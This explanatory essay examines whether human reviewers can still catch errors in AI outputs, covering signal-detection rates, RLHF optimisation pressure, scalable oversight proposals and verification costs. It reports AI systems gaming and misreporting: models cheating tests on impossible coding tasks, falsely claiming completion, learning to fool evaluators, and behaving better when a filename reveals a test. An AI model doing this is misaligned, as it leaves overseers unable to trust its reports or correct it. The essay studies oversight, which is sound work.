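# Can Human Reviewers Still Verify AI Outputs?

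## What it means for a person to verify an AI output

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. For example, a doctor reads a consultation note that software drafted, or a programmer reads a code change that a model wrote. Companies and regulators depend on such checks because nobody can promise that a model's answer will be right. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet a measurable threshold of reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance for AI systems.

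Verification depends largely on whether the person checking would notice a mistake. This may be getting harder, because models now work in more fields, learn from more data than anyone could read, and reach their answers by steps that are difficult to follow. We need to define a few terms before we can test whether people recognise fewer errors as a result.

A reviewer is anyone who decides whether an AI output is correct or acceptable. Researchers also use the terms rater, judge, annotator and overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the wider activity, human oversight, as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. According to the paper, catching errors depends on how detectable they are, on the overseer's ability to spot them, and on whether the available interventions work. The paper also warns that making a person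 responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates only an illusion of control.

### Where people review AI output

The most familiar kind of review happens just before an output is used. Ambient scribes, for example, listen to medical consultations and draft summaries or letters. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the clinician accountable for the accuracy of the record and requires a check every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a guide to AI scribes, describes a similar American workflow in which the doctor reviews the entire note, edits it, deletes anything the software made up, and then signs a personal attestation. The EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires at least two competent people to separately verify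 a remote biometric identification by a high-risk system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

People also review outputs during training. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text and images, then refine it. Much of this refinement uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. A reviewer's mistake at this stage can affect many later outputs. If reviewers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the training rewards confident wrong answers. For mathematics and code, Bengio and colleagues describe how developers can also use "verifiable rewards", which depend on whether the answer is correct rather than on whether people like it.

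People also verify AI outputs when they evaluate a model. They grade its answers, ideally against reference answers established independently of the output. Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often hand part of it to another model. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calculates when this is worthwhile. People label a sample of answers as correct or incorrect, an AI judge grades the rest, and evaluators use the human labels to calibrate the judge. This method beats plain human auditing only when a human label costs more than a certain break-even price, and if the AI judge adds too much uncertainty, the method is never better, whatever a label costs. Even a largely automated evaluation of this kind therefore depends on human labels. Errors in those labels distort the published score, and most readers of the score will never see the answers behind it.

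### Approving is not verifying

Verifying an AI output means establishing that it is correct on grounds other than how convincing it looks, whereas approving it only records a verdict. An observer may be unable to tell which of the two a reviewer has done. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a programmer who verifies a code change has to work out what the code should do, read each altered path, run the tests and compare the outcome with the original task, while one who approves it only has to click a button. Skimming is a decision about whether a careful check is worth the effort, and the book criticizes the remedy of telling people to be more careful.

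Verification is hard because language models are good at producing text that looks convincing. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that generating a text makes it plausible, but that inspecting its surface cannot establish that it is reliable. Bengio and colleagues give an example adapted from real model responses. A riddle describes something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. The answer is a coffee bean. A model that answered without first working through the problem gave "sugar cube" and defended it line by line, claiming that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee and that people keep sugar in high cupboards. Each line of the defence is somewhat plausible, and a reader in a hurry might accept it.

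Approval can also lead to the deletion of the material needed for verification. Once a clinician has signed off an AI scribe's summary as accurate, NHS England allows the organisation to delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. It is sensible not to keep recordings of patients longer than necessary, but the signed note alone doesn't show whether the clinician compared it with the conversation or only glanced at it.

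### What a check can rest on

Most everyday review relies on what the reviewer already knows. A doctor checking an AI-drafted visit note, for example, was in the room and remembers which knee hurt. This method is quick, but reviewers can miss errors without noticing, because misremembering a fact feels much the same as remembering it correctly.

An outside source, such as the recording of the consultation, the statute that a legal memo cites or the laboratory result, gives the reviewer a firmer basis for checking. Some outputs are easier to compare with their source than others. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes plain transcripts as something a qualified user can easily verify, and says that products which only transcribe are probably not medical devices, while those that also summarise probably are. This distinction matches a difference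 in how the outputs are checked. A transcript should match the recording word for word, whereas a summary can contain only true sentences and still omit a patient's allergy.

Reviewers can check some outputs without relying on memory or reference sources. They can redo a calculation by a different method, or run a program on inputs for which the correct result is already known. Such tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. To cover every case, a reviewer can use a formal proof, which is written in a language strict enough for a computer to check each step. A person still has to read the proved statement and judge whether it is the one they wanted proved.

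Many of the outputs that people most want from AI cannot be checked automatically. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies scientific problems of this kind, where models can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can read them. In its method, a model proposes specific errors in a candidate and then tests each one repeatedly, so that most of the bad candidates never reach an expert. The method relies on a fact that also applies to human reviewers, which is that one confirmed fatal error is enough to reject a proof, but finding no errors does not show that the proof is right.

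### Three meanings of "abstract and opaque"

The complaint that AI output has become too abstract or opaque to check runs together three problems, and they do different damage.

Sometimes the output lies outside the reviewer's field. A clinician who used an AI scribe to translate a consultation may be unable to judge the translation, so NHS England suggests an additional check by someone who understands the language. In such cases, the output can still be verified if someone else has the knowledge and time to check it.

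Sometimes nobody can examine a model's training data, partly because it contains billions or trillions of examples. Companies also usually limit what they disclose about their datasets, as Bengio and colleagues report, for reasons that range from protecting trade secrets to concealing unlicensed material. Developers are also using more synthetic data, which models or simulations generate. Without seeing the data, an outsider has trouble telling whether a model worked out an answer or had already been trained on it, or whether a mistake in the output came from a mistake in a source.

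Sometimes reviewers cannot follow the model's reasoning. Information inside a model is spread over billions of numerical parameters, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to an output. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reviewers can read this text, but Bengio and colleagues note that it can be irrelevant or repetitive, and a readable explanation may not accurately describe what the model computed.

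Hidden data and untraceable reasoning don't make verification impossible. If a reviewer recalculates a sum by an independent method and gets the same answer, the sum is correct however the model arrived at it. But the reviewer does lose guidance about where to look for errors. This loss matters most when there is no source, test or proof to check against and the reviewer must rely entirely on their own knowledge. It becomes severe if the subject is also unfamiliar to them.

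### Counting what reviewers miss

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong. Neither rate is enough alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Both rates come from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Measuring either rate requires reference answers or planted errors, which are mistakes deliberately added to the material.

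Terms vary between papers in ways that can mislead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose overseers are language models rather than people, calls the catch rate a "hit rate". It separately counts the hits in which the overseer named the criterion that the output violated, because a generally suspicious overseer will reject some errors by luck. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means accepting correct AI advice and a "false alarm" means accepting incorrect advice, so its false alarms are errors that the person failed to catch. It counts only cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI.

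Two biases affect these rates. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. The AI Act names it as something overseers should stay aware of, and experiments have found it in tasks including medical diagnosis and data labelling. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. When a model's answer agrees with the reviewer's first guess, both biases favour approval. When it disagrees, automation bias still favours approval but confirmation bias favours rejection, and a reviewer with strong confirmation bias may reject a correct answer.

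### A worked example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer flags 25 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Now suppose a better model gets only 10 outputs in 1,000 wrong, while the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

| | 50 wrong in 1,000 | 10 wrong in 1,000 |
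|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 25 | 5 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Correct outputs approved | 855 | 891 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21% | 4.8% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 2.8% | 0.6% |

The better model benefits the people who use its outputs. Even if the reviewer caught nothing, only 10 errors would now get through, compared with the 25 the reviewer missed before. But reviewing has become much less rewarding. The reviewer now has to check 200 outputs to find one error, up from 40, and about 19 in every 20 flags are mistaken.

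If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If 1% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.5% for half of the flags to be right.

Simple accuracy does not show any of this. In the first case, the reviewer gives the right verdict on 880 outputs out of 1,000. Someone who approved everything unread would be right on 950, or on 990 with the better model, so an organisation that scored reviewers by their share of correct verdicts would prefer the person who never looked. Whether catching 25 errors justifies 95 needless second looks depends on how much harm an error would do, which is usually greater for a drug dose than for a restaurant recommendation.

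The example holds skill constant, but real reviewers change their behaviour when errors become rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two experiments in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. Specialists had supplied the reference answers, and the students knew before each block what proportion of the cells would be blasts. As blasts became rarer, the students raised fewer false alarms but missed a larger share of the blasts. When blasts made up 10% of the images, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts.

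At that extreme, when the researchers took the majority verdict of seven students, the share of missed blasts went up, because a majority vote among people who are each more likely to be wrong than right is wrong even more often. The participants were students working for course credit, they were looking at cells rather than AI outputs, and someone who knows that nine in ten cells are harmless has some reason to lean towards "harmless". Still, if reviewers of AI output behave the same way, the second column of the table overstates how many errors they would catch. They would catch fewer than half of the errors that remained, though they would also raise fewer than 99 false alarms.

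## The argument that people will recognise fewer errors

The prediction that people will recognise fewer errors in AI outputs is really about the catch rate. It could come true even while AI improves, because a model might make half as many mistakes as its predecessor and still make ones that reviewers are less likely to notice. AI safety researchers and economists have reached this prediction by different routes, but their arguments rest on roughly the same premises:

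1. People will use AI for more work that no test or answer key can settle, so a reviewer has to judge whether it is correct.
2. On some of this work, reviewers consistently miss the same kinds of error.
3. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
4. AI output keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful, while a careful human check costs as much as before.
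5. Neither help from AI nor the later discovery of errors makes up for these losses.

If all of this is true, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors. Few people would deny that some work lacks an answer key or that reviewers have blind spots. The dispute is mostly about training, costs and possible remedies.

### How the argument developed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems. One of its examples is an office-cleaning robot. A person could judge the robot's work well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that every time the robot needs feedback. The robot therefore has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether anyone can see dirt on the floor, and it could pass that check by hiding the dirt.

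The obstacle in this example is the reviewer's limited time. By 2018, researchers were also asking what to do when a reviewer lacked the ability to judge the work. Some proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Others proposed iterated amplification, which splits a hard question into smaller ones that a person could answer with AI help. Another proposal was recursive reward modelling, which trains AI assistants to help people evaluate the next system.

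The most detailed recent version of the argument comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend. Each generation of agents would help assess whether the next is safe to deploy. The paper argues that this assessment could be convincing but wrong even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both this paper and the debate proposal, and the paper doubts that debate and similar methods can handle this kind of work. Those methods assume that a person can judge each small piece correctly.

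### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

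Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, but almost anyone can see whether there is a bus in it. What the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks also lack clear criteria, but people's verdicts on them are "systematically flawed". An organisation could correct for unrelated mistakes by asking several reviewers and relying on the majority, but if reviewers all tend to make the same mistake, adding more of them will probably not catch it.

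How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who is supervising. A property lawyer may quickly spot a bad clause that a tenant would miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks like this in experiments, because the expert's verdict can serve as the reference answer that non-experts try to reach with different kinds of help.

Crisp tasks often involve fuzzy decisions. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and what to report. Similarly, in ordinary software, a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but a person has to choose the tests. In a blog post on verification, Keles doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

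It is uncertain how much AI work will be hard to supervise. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They expect agents to move on to longer tasks with higher stakes. But developers find it easier to train models on work that is easy to check, so AI may improve fastest where reviewers have the least trouble. The premise that more AI work will lack an answer key is a plausible forecast, but the total amount of such work could grow without its share of all AI work growing.

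The premise that reviewers share blind spots has better support. Bowkis and colleagues point to nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed, with little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. This shows that whole communities of experts can be wrong for decades, but only experiments can measure how often a reviewer misses an error in a particular document.

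### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Reviewers miss errors in human work too, so the argument needs a reason to expect them to miss more in AI work. Bowkis and colleagues give five: unfamiliar mistakes, correlated work, volume, arguments people cannot follow, and optimisation pressure. They are writing about alignment research, and not all of these reasons apply equally well to other fields.

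AI systems can make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, so a reviewer may not think to look for them. In the paper's example, an agent designs a test to find out whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims, but puts the word "scheming" in the test's filename. The model under test could read the name and behave better than it otherwise would. This mistake takes seconds to fix once someone notices it. The same problem could arise in any field. An editor who has worked with junior reporters for years knows roughly where they go wrong, but that knowledge may be little help with an AI-written article. Reviewers can learn, though, and a lawyer who has been misled by one invented citation will probably check the next. The mistakes should therefore become more familiar with experience, unless each new model makes new kinds.

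AI outputs are also likely to be wrong together, because agents share training data, methods and often parameters. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, and are wrong whenever that theory is wrong, the chance is one in ten. This problem affects anyone who combines many AI outputs, for example in a literature review, or who uses one model to check another, but it hardly affects a doctor comparing one note with one recording.

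More AI output makes both problems worse, because it brings more errors in total, more connections between documents to track, and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. This applies wherever output grows faster than the number of reviewers. Whether that happens is partly a management decision, since an organisation can limit output to what its staff can check.

An advanced system might also defend its conclusions with arguments that no person can follow, perhaps because they use concepts that people don't have. Bowkis and colleagues raise this possibility for superintelligent systems, and few everyday outputs are like this. Even when nobody can follow the argument, an independent check of the conclusion may be enough. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of searching for the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size, the kind of problem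 that Google's AlphaEvolve works on. Anyone can check that the eleven fit and measure the outer hexagon, though this doesn't prove that no smaller one would hold them.

Optimisation pressure probably applies most widely. Training on human approval also rewards errors that reviewers miss, so the errors that remain tend to be the kinds people are worst at catching. This could happen wherever approval guides training, including in medical summaries, legal advice and essays. The effect should be weaker where developers reward answers for passing an objective test, although a model may then learn to exploit flaws in the test.

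### A worked example of optimisation pressure

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. Of these, 100 contain a type A error, such as a misspelt drug name, 100 contain a type B error, such as a plausible but wrong dose, and the rest are correct. Reviewers catch 80% of the type A errors and 20% of the type B errors, and they raise no false alarms. They therefore catch 100 of the 200 errors, or 50%.

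The developer discards the 100 flagged outputs and keeps the 900 that the reviewers approved. These still contain 20 type A errors and 80 type B errors, so the error rate has fallen from 20% to 11%. Suppose the developer then trains a new model on the approved outputs, and it makes both types of error at the same rates. Equally skilled reviewers would catch 16 errors of each type in every 900 outputs, or 32 of the 100 errors. The catch rate would drop from 50% to 32%, even though the reviewers are as good at spotting each type as before.

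The developer can repeat the process:

| | Original model | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 20% | 11.1% | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| Share of errors that are type B | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 32% | 23.5% | 20.9% |

The catch rate approaches 20%, the rate for type B alone. The size of each drop depends on how much the catch rate varies from one error to another. If *m* is the average catch rate and *v* is its variance across errors, one round of selection changes the catch rate to *m* − *v* / (1 − *m*). Here *m* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.09, which gives 0.32. If reviewers were equally good at catching every kind of error, *v* would be zero and selection would not lower the catch rate.

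In this example, people who use the outputs are better off with the first retrained model. Reviewers miss about 76 errors in every 1,000 of its outputs, compared with 100 for the original model. Outputs can therefore become safer while the catch rate falls, and anyone who measured only the catch rate would wrongly conclude that things were getting worse.

Training could also make type B errors more common, for instance if the model learns that reviewers approve of confident detail. The first retrained model makes about 89 type B errors per 1,000 outputs. If that number rose above roughly 120 while type A stayed the same, more errors would get past the reviewers than before any training. Simple filtering can't cause such a rise, but RLHF might, because it searches for whatever earns a high score. At least one experiment has found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

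Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence that current models misreport their work. When developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that people miss these errors, because the developers knew the tasks were impossible and so knew that any claim of success was false. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They also propose an experiment that would directly test the claim that people will recognise fewer errors, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

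Even within alignment research, some work is easier to evaluate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes "number-go-up" research, which is judged by whether a metric improves, from normal science and from conceptual research, which is judged mainly by thinking about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith believes that humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating normal science and that much alignment research is of this kind. On this view, conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, and progress in experimental research could help with it. A similar division would apply to law or economics, where some claims depend on data and others on interpretation.

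### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

Economists reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about how models are trained. Catalini and colleagues describe two costs for each task. The first is the cost of automating it:

*H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

Here *H* stands for the complexity of the task, *K* for computing power, *A* for public knowledge and *P* for a company's private knowledge. The second is the cost of having a person verify the result:

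*w* × *t* / *S*

In this formula, *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the true outcome to become known, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler reports some programming errors in milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often anticipate the outcome without waiting for it.

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the result. A company automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person, and it can afford to verify the result when that costs less than its verification budget. As computing power grows, companies therefore automate more tasks whose results they can't afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this set of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

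Hiring more experienced reviewers may not close the gap, because they also charge more. If a senior reviewer needs a quarter of the time a junior one does but charges six times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. The paper also predicts a shortage of experienced reviewers, because people gain experience by doing the routine work that companies are now automating.

One of the model's strong assumptions is close to a matter of definition. Once someone turns a check into an objective procedure, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution, which AI can do cheaply. Verification then covers only the checks nobody has yet automated, so it's unsurprising that it stays expensive. A company that replaced half of its manual checks with reliable tests would make checking much cheaper, even though the model's formula for the remaining half would be unchanged.

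The formula also treats a long wait as if it were expensive expert time. The paper justifies this by saying that the expert remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. That is reasonable for an investor, but less so for a reviewer who signs off a document and has no further liability. And the model assigns no productive value to unverified AI work, although much of it will be correct and useful even if nobody can tell which parts.

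Another difficulty is how the paper measures the problem. It defines a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero, but the two sets might have as little as 20% of all tasks in common, which would leave 40% that companies could affordably automate but not verify. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee that people can check what AI does.

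None of this refutes the central observation that computing power gets cheaper while specialists' time does not. But it means the overall cost of checking AI output could still fall, depending on how much of the checking people can turn into tests.

### The case that checking is easier than producing

The main objection to this argument is that people can often correctly judge work they could never have produced. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. With thousand-digit primes, this is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. Even with a number as small as 8,633, finding the factors by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check them is quick. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable when checking its answer is far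 easier than finding one.

Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that this pattern is very general. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies also spend far less time evaluating employees than the employees spend working, and Leike thinks these evaluations must work at least somewhat, because otherwise promotions and dismissals would be random.

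He also applies the idea to research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take only 12. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time, because both would have rejected most papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers who share a blind spot will miss the same errors. Still, the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, with about 1% of the effort that went into the papers.

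Wei's account draws finer distinctions, because it includes tasks where checking is no easier than solving. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone could invent in a sentence would take years to test. Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests lets a programmer check many solutions quickly.

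From this he derives what he calls the verifier's law, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easier if people agree on what counts as a good solution, if checking is fast and works on many solutions at once, if the check closely tracks quality, and if it can rank solutions by how good they are. The law implies that AI will be less reliable on tasks that are hard to check, which are the tasks where reviewers most need it to be reliable.

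### Wentworth's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks optimists overestimate how well people judge what they receive. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he considers things he has bought, including his keyboard, refrigerator and desk. He expects that if he researched any one of them closely, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no incentive to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to miss flaws in the same way, because they won't know what to pay attention to.

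Wentworth presents this as his view of the world and offers no survey of products to support it. One commenter on the post reports the opposite experience, that learning more about a popular product mostly reveals clever design choices. The commenter adds that a shopper only needs to find something that improves their life, even if a better version is possible. That argument is reasonable for buying a refrigerator but less convincing for an AI safety assessment, where one overlooked flaw could matter more than everything the assessment got right.

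Wentworth's other examples are more persuasive because they show what the reviewer lacks. A reader of a biology paper can look for suspicious statistics, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to establish that its result is true. Someone who receives a large piece of code from a contractor can see whether the app runs, but proving that it has no security holes would require a precise definition of "secure", which may take as much work to write as the code.

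Mathematics provides some support for both sides. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in a large class called NP have solutions that are much harder to find than to check, and Leike cites this belief to support his view. But NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so examples from it are bound to support him. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

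A reviewer can respond by rejecting any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and asking for a simpler one. This is good advice for reviewing AI outputs in general, and although it raises the false-alarm rate, that may be worth it. But it only works when reviewers know that they can't tell whether an output is correct. They will approve a flawed output that looks clear, and optimisation pressure favours such outputs. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal by Leike, objected that rewarding research that looks promising to a human reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer.

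Leike concedes part of this argument. He accepts that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than others, and he expects models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point. He also worries about code that might be dangerous to run. If a reviewer can't run the code, finding a hidden flaw may be harder than rewriting the whole program.

### Whether AI can share the checking

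Leike's answer is to give reviewers AI assistance. An expert might need weeks to find a security hole in a large program. If a model points to a line and explains how an attacker could exploit it, the expert might confirm the problem in minutes, perhaps by trying the attack on a test copy. Leike therefore expects a person with an AI assistant to have an advantage over the AI that produces the work, if the two AIs are equally capable. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he acknowledges that some things are harder to evaluate than to produce. For example, signing your name is easier than judging whether a signature is really yours. But he maintains that academic research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

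The assistant helps more when it finds errors that reviewers miss. The worked example included reviewers whose catch rate had fallen to 32%. If an assistant correctly pointed out 60% of the errors they missed, and they accepted every such warning, the combined catch rate would be about 73%. If the assistant shared most of their blind spots and pointed out only 10% of those errors, the combined rate would be about 39%. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be common and warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence.

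When an assistant reports no more problems, the reviewer still has to trust that it hasn't missed any. Bowkis and colleagues add that splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and that someone must then combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent.

### Whether people find the errors later

Reviewers don't have to catch every mistake if the ones they miss become apparent later. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this happens in most fields. Physicists, for example, eventually abandoned the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Finding mistakes later works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and it isn't an option when the first serious failure would be a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written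 for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, likewise argues that researchers can't simply deploy a possibly dangerous system and see what it does.

The same conditions apply outside AI safety. An error in a restaurant's booking page will probably annoy a customer within a day, and the owner can fix it, but a wrong allergy in a medical record may go unnoticed until the patient receives a drug they are allergic to. A visible failure doesn't always reveal its cause. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers on it do their jobs properly. When it fails, the worker who made one connector doesn't know whether the connector was at fault.

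Finding missed errors later reduces the harm they cause, but reviewers won't catch more errors next time unless somebody tells them what they missed.

### Which tasks support which side

The disagreement arises partly because the two sides compare checking with different things. Leike compares the effort of checking with the effort a person would need to produce the same work, while Catalini and colleagues compare it with the cost of having a machine produce it. Suppose a report takes a person 40 hours to write and four hours to check. Checking is easier than writing, as Leike says, and here it takes a tenth of the time. But that still leaves a reviewer short of time if AI produces 100 such reports in a week. With 40 hours available, the reviewer can check ten of them properly or spend 24 minutes on each.

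The optimists have a strong case when a reviewer has a reliable test, a source to compare with or a result that anyone can observe, and when a missed error would show up soon and do little damage. Factoring, puzzles, transcripts with a recording, and software functions with thorough tests meet these conditions. Reviewers could check such work even when it comes from AI systems far more capable than they are.

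The pessimists have the better case when the reviewer has to establish that nothing is wrong, when the output leaves out important information, or when the consequences appear too late to help the reviewer. Examples include checking whether code is secure, whether a surprising scientific paper is true, and whether long-term medical advice or a safety assessment of an advanced AI system is sound. In these cases, the reviewer cannot safely assume that a convincing output is correct, and even if an assistant finds some errors, the reviewer still does not know how many remain.

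Some parts of an output can be easy to verify while others are hard. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. That is true of posting a photograph, but a layperson would have no idea whether the site was leaking passwords.

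## What can be learned by inspecting training data and model reasoning

When reviewers can't test an output directly, they may look for clues in how the model produced it. The training data might contain the source of a false claim, and the chain of thought might reveal a bad assumption. If nobody can inspect either, reviewers lose those clues, which is one reason to expect errors to become harder to recognise. How much harder depends on how useful the clues were.

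### How much of the data a person could read

Language models first learn from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Developers then add smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, which often include synthetic data. In the last stage, they train the model on example conversations, on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and on problems that the model attempts repeatedly, with a reward for success. The transcripts of those attempts are also training data, but published datasets usually contain only the problems.

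Unusually, anyone can download all the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each part. The last column below shows an estimate of how long one person would need to read each part, assuming that a token (the unit of text a model processes) is about three quarters of a word and the person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

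| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Working years to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion | 114,000 |
| Middle stage | 81 million | 34 billion | 850 |
| Final stage | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion | 40 |

A team of 40 could read the final stage in a year, but no organisation could read the whole collection.

Reviewers can learn about training data by reading a random sample of it. If one document in 1,000 has a particular flaw, a sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one with that flaw. Sampling usually misses rare problems. If 100 of the 3.2 billion documents repeat the same false claim about a drug, the chance that a sample of 3,000 includes any of them is about 1 in 10,000. A text search would find them at once, but only if reviewers have the data and know which claim to search for.

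### What developers disclose

Most outsiders don't have access to the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly assessment of AI developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and that companies are most opaque about their training data and computing power. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several of its 100 indicators stricter, and some of the 13 companies, such as DeepSeek and xAI, were new to the index, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies withdrew information they used to publish. Scores also varied widely between companies, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out.

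The EU now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* finds significant shortcomings in the official template but calls the mandate the best available chance to learn what goes into the leading models. Open-source developers disclose the most. Summaries like these could help a regulator or a copyright holder, but they would do little for someone checking a single answer, who would need to know whether a particular false statement was in the data.

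### Tracing an output to training text

OLMoTrace searches the full training data of OLMo models for the wording of an answer. It uses something like an alphabetical index of every passage in the data to look up each part of the answer almost instantly. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps the ones that are long and contain uncommon words. For each of these, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by relevance. The slowest step takes about 4.5 seconds for a 458-token answer.

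In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the original web page and judge whether to trust it. This helps a reviewer, although an ordinary search engine might have found an equally good page. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the model to write the statement. They also warn that a match is not evidence that the statement is true; a popular myth, for instance, would match many documents.

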